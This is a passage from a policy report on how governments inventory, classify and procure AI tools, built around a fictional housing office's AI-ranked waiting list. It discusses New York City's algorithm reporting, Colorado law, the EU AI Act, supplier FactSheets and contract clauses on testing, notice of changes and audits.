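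Suppose the old model gave families with a certain urgent need a score of 70, and the new one gives the same kind of family an 82. If the software puts files scored by the old model in March and by the new one in June into a single list, the June families move ahead even though their need for a flat is no more urgent. It is hard to know how often suppliers change models without telling customers, because customers who never heard of a change can't report it.

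New York City's yearly list of algorithmic tools, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026), has a field for agencies to report whether a tool changed during the year. The child-welfare agency used it to explain that it had retrained a model it had built to select investigations for extra review, partly because policies and practices had shifted. But an agency that buys a tool can fill in the field only if the supplier tells it about changes.

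An office can also test for changes by running the same set of, say, thirty invented applications through the software every month and comparing the scores. A language model may score the same application slightly differently each time, so the office should first run the set several times in one day to measure the normal variation. If the scores later shift by more than that, or the applications rank in a different order, the office has reason to call the supplier. The test would not identify the new model, and it could miss a change that affects only kinds of families not included in the invented applications.

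### Building an inventory

An inventory is an organisation's working list of its AI, and it need not be public. Each search method misses some of the AI, so the order of the methods matters.

The search can start with spending records, since they already exist and don't depend on anyone's memory. It should include suppliers' invoices, as well as payment-card statements and expense claims, where small monthly subscriptions will show up. Spending records don't show free tools. They also don't show the housing feature, because the city paid the supplier the same amount before and after the update.

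Contracts and software lists come next. The IT department usually has a list of installed programs and a record of the online services that staff sign in to with work accounts. The city should add piggyback contracts, pilots and agreements for donated tools to these records. Someone then reads each product's release notes, which describe what every update changed, back to the date of the contract. This could turn up the "suggested priority" column without anyone leaving their desk. Monitoring the city's network is less useful, because if the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the request to the language model goes out from there and never crosses the city's network.

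Then someone has to ask the staff, and the wording matters because many users of voice assistants in Gallup's survey did not report using AI. A good question describes what AI does without naming it: "Does any screen show you a score, ranking, suggestion or summary that no colleague wrote?" A housing officer who has never thought of the column as AI could answer that easily. A second question should ask whether staff paste work text into a website or app that writes, translates or transcribes for them. The city has to promise not to punish honest answers, or staff with private accounts will say no.

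Once the city has a list of systems that may use AI, it can write to the suppliers. At this stage the city needs to know only which features use machine learning or a language model, when each one started, whose model it uses and what data it sends.

Every tool then needs a named owner in the office that uses it. For the waiting list, this would be the head of allocations rather than someone in IT, because she sees how officers use the number and has the authority to tell them to ignore it.

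Finally, the city needs triggers for checking again, because a yearly check alone is too slow. New York City's agencies report by 31 December and the technology office publishes by the end of March, so a child-welfare model that went into use in February 2025 appeared on the public list thirteen months later. The owner should check again whenever release notes list a new feature, a contract comes up for renewal, a colleague notices a new column or button, or the invented files produce unexpected numbers.

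The city can also estimate how many tools it has missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the search of records finds 12 tools and a separate staff survey finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The survey found half of the tools in the records. If it also found half of all tools, there are about 20 in total. The two searches together found 16, so about 4 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because a tool that everyone uses tends to turn up in both searches, while a tool on one person's phone tends to turn up in neither.

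### New York City's list of its own tools

New York City has tried to track its own algorithms since 2019, when Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post to manage them. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, has since examined the results twice.

The first audit appeared in 2023. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), an article in a New York politics magazine, agencies reported 23 tools to the city in 2020, and the city published 16. The city left out tools that the Department of Probation had reported, advising that they did not need disclosure. The Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to write personalised lesson plans. Tools in a pilot phase could be left off the list. The auditors looked closely at four agencies, and only the child-welfare agency kept detailed records of its AI. The Department of Buildings said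 it used no AI itself. It let approved inspectors use AI to examine building facades but did not know which tools they used, because it did not think overseeing this was its job.

A 2022 law, Local Law 35, requires New York City agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use every year. The number of reported tools rose from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 at 19 agencies in 2025. The list doesn't show whether this growth came from more AI use or better reporting. *AI and the City*, a November 2026 article in the urban-policy journal Vital City, still counted New York among the few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use.

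The other 39 agencies that took part in 2025, including the Department of Probation, the Department of Buildings, the housing department and the public housing authority, reported no tools. An agency may report none because it has no AI, because it thinks its AI falls outside the law, or because nobody looked. The technology office can't easily find out which. Its representative told a council hearing in October 2024 that agencies certify their own reports and that the office had no way to verify them all independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

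DiNapoli's follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory and still relied on agencies to self-report, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). As of April, the technology office had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported, and agencies still did not agree on what counts as AI.

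The city council had already voted for a remedy, the GUARD Act, on 25 November 2025. City & State (2025) described this package of bills as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The central bill, which passed 48–0 (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 199*, 2024), creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of a tool before an agency uses it, take complaints from the public and order corrections. It must also publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed (New York City Council, 2025). The city was due to set up the office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the budget provided for six posts, but it had announced nothing about the office's work by the time the magazine covered the follow-up audit.

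Six people could not search 58 agencies by hand, but they could run the fish-counting check on a few agencies each year, starting with those that reported zero.

### Which tools count

New York City's list has a broad test for inclusion. A tool belongs on it if it uses machine learning or similar data analysis, if it makes *or assists* decisions, and if those decisions materially affect the public, for instance their access to services. The housing tool meets all three criteria. Laws that impose duties on the user or supplier usually have stricter tests, which vary from law to law.

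New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. Under rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, an employer meets this test if it relies on a score, ranking or similar simple output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet the test, and few have published the audits that the law requires.

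The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as covering employment decision tools, so the law does not apply to a waiting list for flats. It could apply if the supplier sold the same column to employers for ranking job applications. An employer that works down the list in the software's order relies on the number alone, so the law applies. Another employer might put the number on a scorecard with experience, qualifications and a written test, each worth 25 points out of 100. That employer is exempt because the number weighs no more than the other factors.

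The scorecard can understate the software's influence. The software's number counts for only a quarter of the decision, but it can determine who gets an interview. This happens when nearly everyone near the top has full marks for experience and qualifications, which are worth 50 points, and their test results are within two or three points of each other.

Colorado's phrase, "materially influence", covers more cases. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says an output qualifies if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The second employer's number would probably qualify, though the attorney general may still issue guidance on the phrase. The law excludes tools that only summarise or present information for a person to review. If the housing office hid the number and kept the two-line summary, it could claim this exclusion.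 Yet if the summary omits that the applicant's son has asthma, an officer who reads nothing else may turn the family down as a result.

The AI Act lists sensitive uses but exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence the decision. An exempt system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives searching, indexing and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's health or economic situation.

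The supplier could not rely on the argument that its score only prepares an officer's decision, because using a doctor's letter and other information to score how urgently a family needs a flat is profiling. The argument is stronger for the summary alone, although picking out what matters in a medical letter comes close to evaluating the patient.

The table treats the hiring test as if it covered housing.

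| How the housing office uses the feature | New York City's hiring test | Colorado | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers work down the list in the software's order | Applies | Applies | High-risk |
| The number supplies 25 of 100 points, like three other criteria | Does not apply | Probably applies | High-risk |
| Officers see only the summary | Does not apply | Does not apply if the tool only summarises | Possibly exempt |

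The result under the AI Act depends less on the individual office, because the supplier claims the exemption based on the purpose it intends for the system. But an office can still change the result by giving the system a new purpose. If a supplier sold a system only for writing summaries, and one city's staff changed the instructions so that the model also returned a priority score, the new purpose would be high-risk. That city, but not others using the unaltered system, would then take on the supplier's duties under the Act.

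A single government can list a product at one agency and omit it at another. New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025, contained 19 tools from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The state's homeland security department listed Dataminr, an AI service that watches for threats. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) cites contract records showing that the State Police use it too, but the inventory does not include the police. A spokesperson told Zou that the police use it only for notifications, not for criminal investigations. That may explain the omission, but agencies can also ask to withhold tools for safety or privacy reasons, and neither the police nor the state's technology office would say whether the police had submitted anything.

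An organisation can avoid some of this by listing everything it finds before deciding which laws apply. It keeps any tool it judges exempt in the inventory, with the reason for the exemption and the name of the person who decided. If the housing office later turns the number back on, the owner can see that the old reason no longer holds.

### The housing tool's entry

New York City's format is a good starting point, and the child-welfare agency's "Housing Prioritization" entry shows how it works for a similar tool. That model ranks families by their risk of applying for a homeless shelter, to help the agency decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers. The fictional entry below uses most of the city's fields and adds fields for the owner, the underlying model, the decision on scope and the next review date.

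| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | "Suggested priority" column in the case-management software |
| Owner | Head of allocations, housing office |
| First used | March 2026, after a routine update; a staff survey revealed it in September 2026 |
| Purpose | Setting the order in which officers open files, for about forty flats a month |
| Computation type | Ranking, by a score from 0 to 100 |
| Autonomy | Monitored |
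| Frequency of use | Daily |
| People affected | Everyone on the waiting list |
| Supplier | The case-management software company |
| Underlying model | Another company's language model; version unknown, question sent to the supplier on 14 September 2026 |
| Training data | Unknown to the city |
| Input | Applicants' free-text answers and doctors' letters (health data), with the supplier's instructions |
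| Output | Two-line summary and a number |
| Known errors | No measurements yet; officers will re-read 200 files in January 2027 |
| Scope | High-risk under the AI Act, because it scores people's health and circumstances |
| Next check | March 2027, or sooner after an update, a change of model or an unexpected result on the invented files |

The autonomy field is the most open to dispute. New York City uses four levels. An "informative" tool gives staff an output that they can use or ignore, and a "supervised" one needs their permission before it acts. A "monitored" tool acts unless someone overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" one acts without them. The housing office's software sorts the list before an officer sees it, and the order stands unless somebody changes it. That makes "informative" a doubtful label, though the office would be tempted to use it because officers may open the files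 in any order. The child-welfare agency calls its housing tool informative, but its ranking is only one of several ways it finds families to consider, and a service provider meets the family and assesses its needs before offering a voucher. The fictional office has no other way of finding the families at the bottom of its list.

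## Getting information from suppliers

The housing office's inventory entry is missing the language model's version, training data and errors, and the city doesn't have this information. Two companies each have part of it, and the office has to persuade them to share it.

### What the office cannot find out alone

Before an office lets a system affect people, it needs to know six things.

| Question | In the housing case | Who can answer |
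|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Did the supplier intend the number to set the order of the list, or only to help officers skim it? | Supplier |
| Whose model does it use? | Which model and version, and can the office stay on that version? | Supplier |
| What data does it involve? | What did the model learn from? Which parts of a file leave the city, and who keeps them? | Model developer for the training data, supplier for the rest |
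| How well does it work on people like ours? | How many urgent families end up near the top, including those who write in a second language? | Supplier |
| When does it fail? | Does it miss facts in long letters or scanned pages? | Both |
| How will we hear about changes? | Who tells the office about a new model or new instructions? | Supplier, which depends on the model developer |

The office cannot see the supplier's instructions or the model's training records. Officers can measure performance on their own files, and the office plans to do so in January 2027, but by then the column will have sorted the list for ten months and helped to allocate about 400 flats. The supplier also sees the feature in use by many customers, so it can spot a failure that affects one family in a thousand long before a single office would notice a pattern.

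Sometimes neither company has the answer, because neither has tested the feature on housing applications. A written statement that the feature is untested is still useful, because a buyer can act on it.

### What each company owes the next

The AI Act imposes duties at each stage of the supply chain. A model developer must give documentation to companies that build its model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and cover the tasks the model suits, the developer's rules on acceptable use, technical limits such as the maximum length of an input, and the type and origin of the training data. The duty applies to models launched since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the Act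 classes the model as a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

The supplier of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety or rights, and how staff should oversee the system. The supplier must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which gives it some discretion.

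The supplier of the housing software can therefore already ask the model developer for documentation. The city may have no similar right to documentation from the supplier until 2030, because the high-risk duties don't apply to older public-sector systems until then.

From January 2027, Colorado will require a system's "developer", usually the supplier, to tell deployers its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, "to the extent known". The developer must also explain how to use and monitor the system and how a person should review its results. The statute does not require any test results, so a supplier could comply fully without telling the housing office how often the number is wrong. The 2024 law it replaced listed testing among the subjects of a developer's documentation, as the law firm Goodwin points out in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing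 and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

| | Model developer to supplier (AI Act) | Supplier to deployer (AI Act, high-risk systems) | Developer to deployer (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Suitable tasks, acceptable use, general capabilities | Intended purpose, foreseeable risks | Intended and harmful uses, known limitations |
| Training data | Type, origin and selection | Relevant details, when appropriate | Categories, as far as known |
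| Test results | None for a specific use | Accuracy, and results for groups when appropriate | None |
| Changes | Documentation kept current | Changes planned in advance | Notice of every material update |

Colorado is stricter about changes. A developer must tell each deployer, within a reasonable time, about any update that is likely to affect the results in a way that matters for the intended use. Updates include changes to model parameters and default settings, so a new language model behind the housing column would count if it shifted the scores. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they are out. Under such a rule, somebody at the city should have heard about the column in March 2026, six months before the staff survey found it.

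The law is weaker where a supplier builds on another company's model. Under the August draft of the attorney general's rules, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to get the upstream developer's required documentation and pass it on, Byte Back reported. But if the maker of a general language model does not count as a developer under the statute, it does not have to provide that documentation, and the supplier has only what the maker chooses to publish.

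The draft rules also put pressure on deployers to get information from suppliers. The statute requires a deployer to give an unsuccessful applicant certain facts about the system, but only those the developer has supplied. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that a deployer that can't give the main reasons for an unfavourable result would breach the draft rules. It concludes that employers could not use a tool whose supplier can't produce those reasons. Another law firm, Seyfarth, warns that deployers may have to name the original source of data they received through a broker, and that a supplier's usual assurance of lawful collection would not identify that source.

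The October draft went further and presumed that a deployer knows where its supplier's data come from. Crenshaw called this unworkable for businesses with long supply chains and asked the attorney general to limit the duty to the source that gave the deployer the data directly. The presumption gives buyers a strong reason to ask about data sources before signing, and suppliers a reason to answer, since they would otherwise lose customers in Colorado. It is harsher on an office that already depends on a product. Johnson and colleagues met city staff who could not switch off AI features in software they needed. Such an office could break the law because its supplier did not disclose its data sources.

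### Thirty-nine completed FactSheets

American cities began asking suppliers for this information before any of these duties applied. When staff in San José asked companies about privacy and data use, they hesitated to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other governments reported the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition. A supplier can ignore one city more easily than hundreds that ask the same questions, and the coalition had over 850 member agencies by August 2025.

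The GovAI Coalition's main tool is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers. It covers nearly everything in the six-question table above. The questions cover training data, the conditions in which the system performs poorly, the errors it can make, and whether customers can stay on an old model after an update. Suppliers write whatever they like in each box. The coalition keeps the completed sheets in a registry where governments can look for products, and suppliers that want to join must fill one in.

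Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined how well this works. They collected 39 sheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information.

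Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 sheets scored a 3. On training data, 22 sheets scored a 1. One of these suppliers wrote that it had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any language model. Another ten sheets scored a 2, typically because the supplier named a kind of data, such as past permit files, without saying which cities it came from.

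Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results. Of these, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, but gave no number. No sheet scored a 3. Even the better answers left out the method. One supplier of an office chatbot reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90% but did not describe the test, and another claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the suppliers that reported results had used a public dataset, so nobody outside those companies could repeat the tests.

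The scores measure how much suppliers wrote, and nobody checked whether it was true. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a sheet is complete. The sample probably makes the industry look more transparent than it is, because these suppliers had all chosen to take part in a transparency scheme. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that the participants are not representative and that another team might apply the scale differently. Differences in scoring matter for the line between a 1 and a 2 on training data, but much less for the finding on performance, since a reader can easily see whether a sheet contains a number.

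### Why suppliers say so little

Suppliers told the researchers that they used the FactSheet to sell their products. The registry may be the first place a city sees a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some answered the performance question with time savings, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write a report. Buyers may well care about time savings, but these figures don't show whether the reports are accurate. Some officials encouraged the sales approach. A finance specialist in a small city did not want technical detail and asked only, "how does it solve the problem?"

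Suppliers, especially small firms without lawyers, also worry about who else will read the sheet. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone, including a rival company, request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge".

Suppliers often do not know the answer because many build on another company's model, and that company does not tell them what data it used or under what licences. Some stated on the sheet that they only integrate other companies' models. The AI Act's duty on model developers addresses this problem, but a supplier with only American customers can't rely on it.

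These reasons explain missing training data better than missing test results. A supplier that rents a language model can't describe the data it was trained on, but it can run its own product on a few hundred cases and publish the number of mistakes without revealing its methods. Some suppliers may have no suitable cases, because real housing files are confidential and a new company has few customers to ask. Others may not have tested, or may have withheld a poor result. The researchers do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and the sheets don't show which explanation is right. But as long as buyers accept "high accuracy", a supplier has little to gain by giving a figure.

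### The sheet as an opening question

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that officials should not rely on the FactSheet as a technical evaluation, and recommend combining it with pilots, system testing and independent audits. They still think it is useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist in one city described a supplier that felt safe enough to give imperfect answers because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'", and the two then worked on the system together. Even a vague answer shows the buyer what to ask next. If a supplier writes that results "totally depend on the use case", the buyer can describe its own use and ask again. If a supplier says that human reviewers deal with bias, the buyer can ask who they are, what they see and how often they change a result.

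This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is what interviewees remembered, not a count of how many thin sheets led to fuller answers later. A conversation also takes expertise that many agencies lack. A supplier is most willing to talk before the buyer signs, but the housing office would be asking about a feature that is already running under an old contract. A tenants' association can't use what a supplier says on the phone unless somebody writes it down, so the tool's owner should add each answer, with its date, to the inventory entry.

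### A weak answer rewritten

Suppose the housing office sends its supplier the FactSheet's question about performance and receives this:

> Suggested Priority delivers high accuracy, confirmed by extensive internal validation and positive customer feedback, and helps housing teams process applications up to three times faster.

The office can't check any of it. The supplier does not say what it counts as accurate, what it tested or what "three times faster" compares. An answer that the office could check would look more like this:

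> In May 2026 we tested version 4.2 on 600 past applications, 200 from each of three cities that use the product. In each city, two housing officers read the files without seeing our scores and agreed on the 40 most urgent. The 40 applications we ranked most urgent in each city included 87 of those 120 families (73%). We found 18 of the 36 urgent families who had written in a second language (50%) and 69 of the other 84 (82%). We most often missed families whose need appeared only in a doctor's letter. We have not tested letters longer than five pages. We will repeat the test before changing the model or our instructions, and will send you the results.

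The office can phone the three cities. It can see that the feature does much better than chance, since randomly ordered lists would have found about 24 of the 120 families, but still misses more than a quarter of the urgent cases. The office can also repeat the test, because its own plan for January has the same design. If the software's top 40 contains 28 of the 40 families its officers pick out, the supplier's figure looks right for this city too. If it contains only 15, something about the city's applicants or letters makes the software work less well there.

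The test included only 36 second-language families, so the true rate for that group could plausibly lie anywhere from 34% to 66%. For the other applicants, the range is about 73% to 89%. The ranges don't overlap, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the office should ask the supplier what it is doing about it. The test treats the officers' judgement as correct, so it would miss any mistake that officers and software share.

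The second answer makes the same product look worse. A supplier that answers this way may lose the sale to one that writes "high accuracy", so honest suppliers need some protection from vague competitors.

### Getting better answers

The city could split the answers into a public sheet and a confidential annex. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned suppliers that the coalition might publish what they wrote, and a cautious company will answer such a form guardedly. An annex could hold the supplier's exact instructions to the model and the details of its test files, while the error rates stay on the public sheet. The city can't promise more secrecy than its public-records law allows, so its lawyers should tell suppliers in advance what it could withhold. Suppliers will be tempted to move everything awkward into the annex, so the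 public sheet should list what the annex contains. Similarly, under Colorado's law, a developer that withholds information a deployer needs for its own notices and explanations has to tell the deployer so.

Changing the FactSheet could make evasion harder. A single box now asks what the performance measures are, how well the system does on them, and how the user can monitor it. A supplier can answer the first question and skip the second, and 18 did roughly that. Separate boxes for the measure, the result, the number of cases, their source, the date and the worst result for any group would make missing answers obvious, as long as suppliers may answer "not tested". Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed also wanted a menu of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A fixed format would let buyers compare products, but suppliers could still choose easy test cases. The coalition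 could prevent this by writing a set of invented applications, keeping them secret and running every ranking tool on them.

Certification would spare each city from reading every sheet. Officials already treat security certificates such as SOC 2 as a sign that a company is well run, but no comparable certificate exists for a system's accuracy or bias. Kuehnert and colleagues asked interviewees about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", and they advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the sheets alone. Such a certificate would reward vendors for writing well. To assess the product, the certifier would have to test it, which would be close to an independent audit. Even then, the results might not hold for a city whose applicants differ from those in the test. As a cheaper option, Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments tell each other how the products they bought have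 worked out.

Penalties for false statements would help only if the statements are precise. Nobody can prove that "high accuracy" is false, but an investigator could check a figure such as "87 of 120" against the test files. Penalties also make it safer for suppliers to leave a required box blank than to fill it in, unless a blank is itself a violation.

Under the AI Act, a supplier that omits required instructions or breaks its other duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A separate fine for misleading information covers only what companies tell authorities and official assessors, so it would not apply to a false answer on a buyer's questionnaire.

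In Colorado, a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin notes that the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

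Colorado's rules on discrimination claims give suppliers another reason to document their systems, but also a reason to describe the intended use as narrowly as they can. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the developer is liable for discriminatory results if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, and the deployer is liable if it used the system in some other way. The housing software's documentation might call the number "for information only" even though the software sorts the waiting list by it. The office should ask the supplier to correct either the documentation or the software, because if officers follow the software's order and a discrimination claim follows, the supplier will cite that phrase to argue that the office is liable.

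## Setting conditions when buying AI

A housing office that sends its supplier a questionnaire learns only what the supplier is willing to write. A contract can require the supplier to show that the software works before the city pays for it. If a ranking tool fails the test, the city refuses it and the applicant's file never goes through it, so she has no notice to read and no ranking to appeal. I think this protects people who can't choose a system better than a notice does, provided the buyer sets the right test and is able to reject the software.

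### Rules for public buyers

The most detailed American rules cover federal purchases, so they do not apply to a city's purchases. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies how to buy AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep evaluating the product afterwards.

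A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to housing, credit or a job. Agencies must stop or pause such a system if it does not meet the minimum safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

OMB's purchasing memorandum exempts ordinary commercial software, such as a word processor, that happens to include AI features. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses besides AI. If a federal office bought the housing software, the rules would probably apply, because suppliers make such software specially for government. They would probably not apply if an officer shortened the doctor's letter with a word processor's summary button, although that summary could just as easily leave out the boy's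 asthma.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has closed part of that gap. Its new contract clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule after public comment.

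Governments can use purchasing conditions for political ends too. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The General Services Administration removed most of that wording from its contract clause after two rounds of comments, but the clause still lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that people could read "ideological" in very different ways, and that contractors should be able to understand what the government requires of them. A condition based on error rates is much clearer to contractors, because both sides can count errors.

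The European Commission supports a network of public buyers that publishes template clauses. The high-risk version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (European Commission, 2025), is a working document that does not state the Commission's official position, and it binds a supplier only if a buyer puts it in a contract. The fictional city may have no right to the supplier's documentation under the AI Act until 2030, but it could use these clauses to get that right when it next renews the software.

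The clauses need work before a city can use them. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 revision minor and says its commentary does little to explain how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. The data section also assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets behind the system. The housing supplier rents its language model and has never seen the training data, so it could not honestly sign that section unchanged.

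IEEE (2025), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the whole purchasing process in 177 pages and costs $172. The IEEE Standards Association lists its stages as defining the problem, planning, inviting proposals, evaluating the products and carrying out the contract. A city that starts by defining the problem might find that it has too few staff to read letters and doesn't need a ranking.

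British guidance on buying AI is largely advisory. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers public contracts in general and usually requires buyers to set and publish at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million. An error rate could be one of them, but software for a single housing office would rarely cost that much. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2020, is stricter. A department that uses bought software to make or support decisions about people must secure the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders review it.

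| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Testing, continued evaluation, protection against dependence on one supplier | US federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | In force for tenders since 30 September 2025 and for later renewals |
| GSA clause | Notice of harmful changes, government right to assess and suspend the model | Contractors that sell language-model products under GSA contracts | In force since 19 October 2026, formal rule still to come |
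| EU model clauses | Tests against preset limits, logs, yearly audits | Parties that put them in a contract | Voluntary |
| IEEE 3119 | A step-by-step purchasing process | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary, published May 2025 |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Performance indicators for large contracts, nothing specific to AI | Most public bodies outside Scotland | In force since February 2025 |
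| Canadian directive | Right to access and test bought systems | Federal departments | In force since 2020 |

None of these instruments requires an American or Canadian city to do anything, so a city that wants their protection has to copy the useful terms into its own contracts.

### Test access and notice of changes

The buyer must be able to test the product on its own cases, which the supplier must not see beforehand. OMB requires both for an agency's independent evaluations, and wants the test data to resemble real use as closely as possible. If the housing office shared its test files in advance, the supplier could adjust its instructions to the model until the model handled those files correctly, which might not improve the results for the next few hundred applicants.

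Buyers often get access to a product too late. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind a supplier's paywall, and several interviewees regretted terms they had agreed to before a harm appeared. A city could instead sign a contract for a short trial that ends in the test, then sign the full contract if the software passes. It should also secure the right to publish the results. OMB forbids only contracts that stop an agency from disclosing a supplier's test methods and results *internally*.

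Passing a test once proves little if the supplier later changes the model. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the output more biased, weakens the safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or truthful. But without testing, the contractor may not know that a change was harmful. If a new model merely scored some families higher than the old one had, neither set of scores would be clearly worse, so the contractor could reasonably not report the change even though it reordered the waiting list.

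The EU clauses have a similar gap. They require updated documentation after a "substantial modification", but a change doesn't count as one if the supplier planned for it in its original assessment. OMB suggests that agencies consider asking suppliers to give notice before adding a new AI feature. It also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet the performance standard before release, and that the supplier go back to the old version if it doesn't.

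The housing office could combine these ideas in one sentence: "The supplier will tell the office 30 days before it changes the model, its version or its instructions, and will keep the old version running until the new one has passed the office's test." The supplier can't keep that promise if the model developer retires the old version before the new one passes. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on any retirement date as soon as it learns of one, and to switch the column off if no tested version is available.

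### Logs, audits and explanations

Under the EU clauses, the system must automatically log what it does, in enough detail to trace situations that put people's health, safety or rights at risk. The supplier stores the logs under its control and hands them over when the contract ends. Immediate access for the buyer is optional, but the city should require it, because an applicant who complains during the contract can't wait for it to end. Three of the 19 city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed described suppliers that refused to give cities data collected on the cities' own staff or residents.

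For each application, the log should record the text sent to the model, the model's version, the supplier's instructions at the time, the summary, the number and any change an officer made. Someone could later use these records to work out why the woman's file was placed where it was. The log would also hold her son's medical details, so the contract has to limit who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it.

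The EU clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the auditors find a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions. It pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, for the supplier's reasonable costs. A small city may decide it can't afford an audit.

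An audit of the housing supplier would not cover the company that made the language model, because that company has no contract with the city. The GSA clause deals with this through "flow-down", in which a contractor must impose the same duties on its subcontractors. The final version covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Under a clause like this, the model's maker would owe duties to the city because it receives the doctors' letters.

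An optional EU clause requires the supplier to help the public body explain to an affected person how the system contributed to a decision, and lets the body share the supplier's information with that person. As written, the duty extends to the source code and the datasets. The housing supplier can't provide the training data, and nobody could trace an applicant's score of 43 to particular items in it. But the supplier can provide the applicant's summary and the instructions that told the model what to look for, so the city should name both in the contract rather than rely on a general promise of help.

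### Leaving, or switching off one feature

OMB tells agencies to include contract terms that keep them from getting stuck with one supplier, such as clear licence terms, help with the handover, and data in a form that another company can use. Under the GSA clause, if the government ends the contract because of a breach, the contractor must pay towards removing its system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The government may also suspend the language model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

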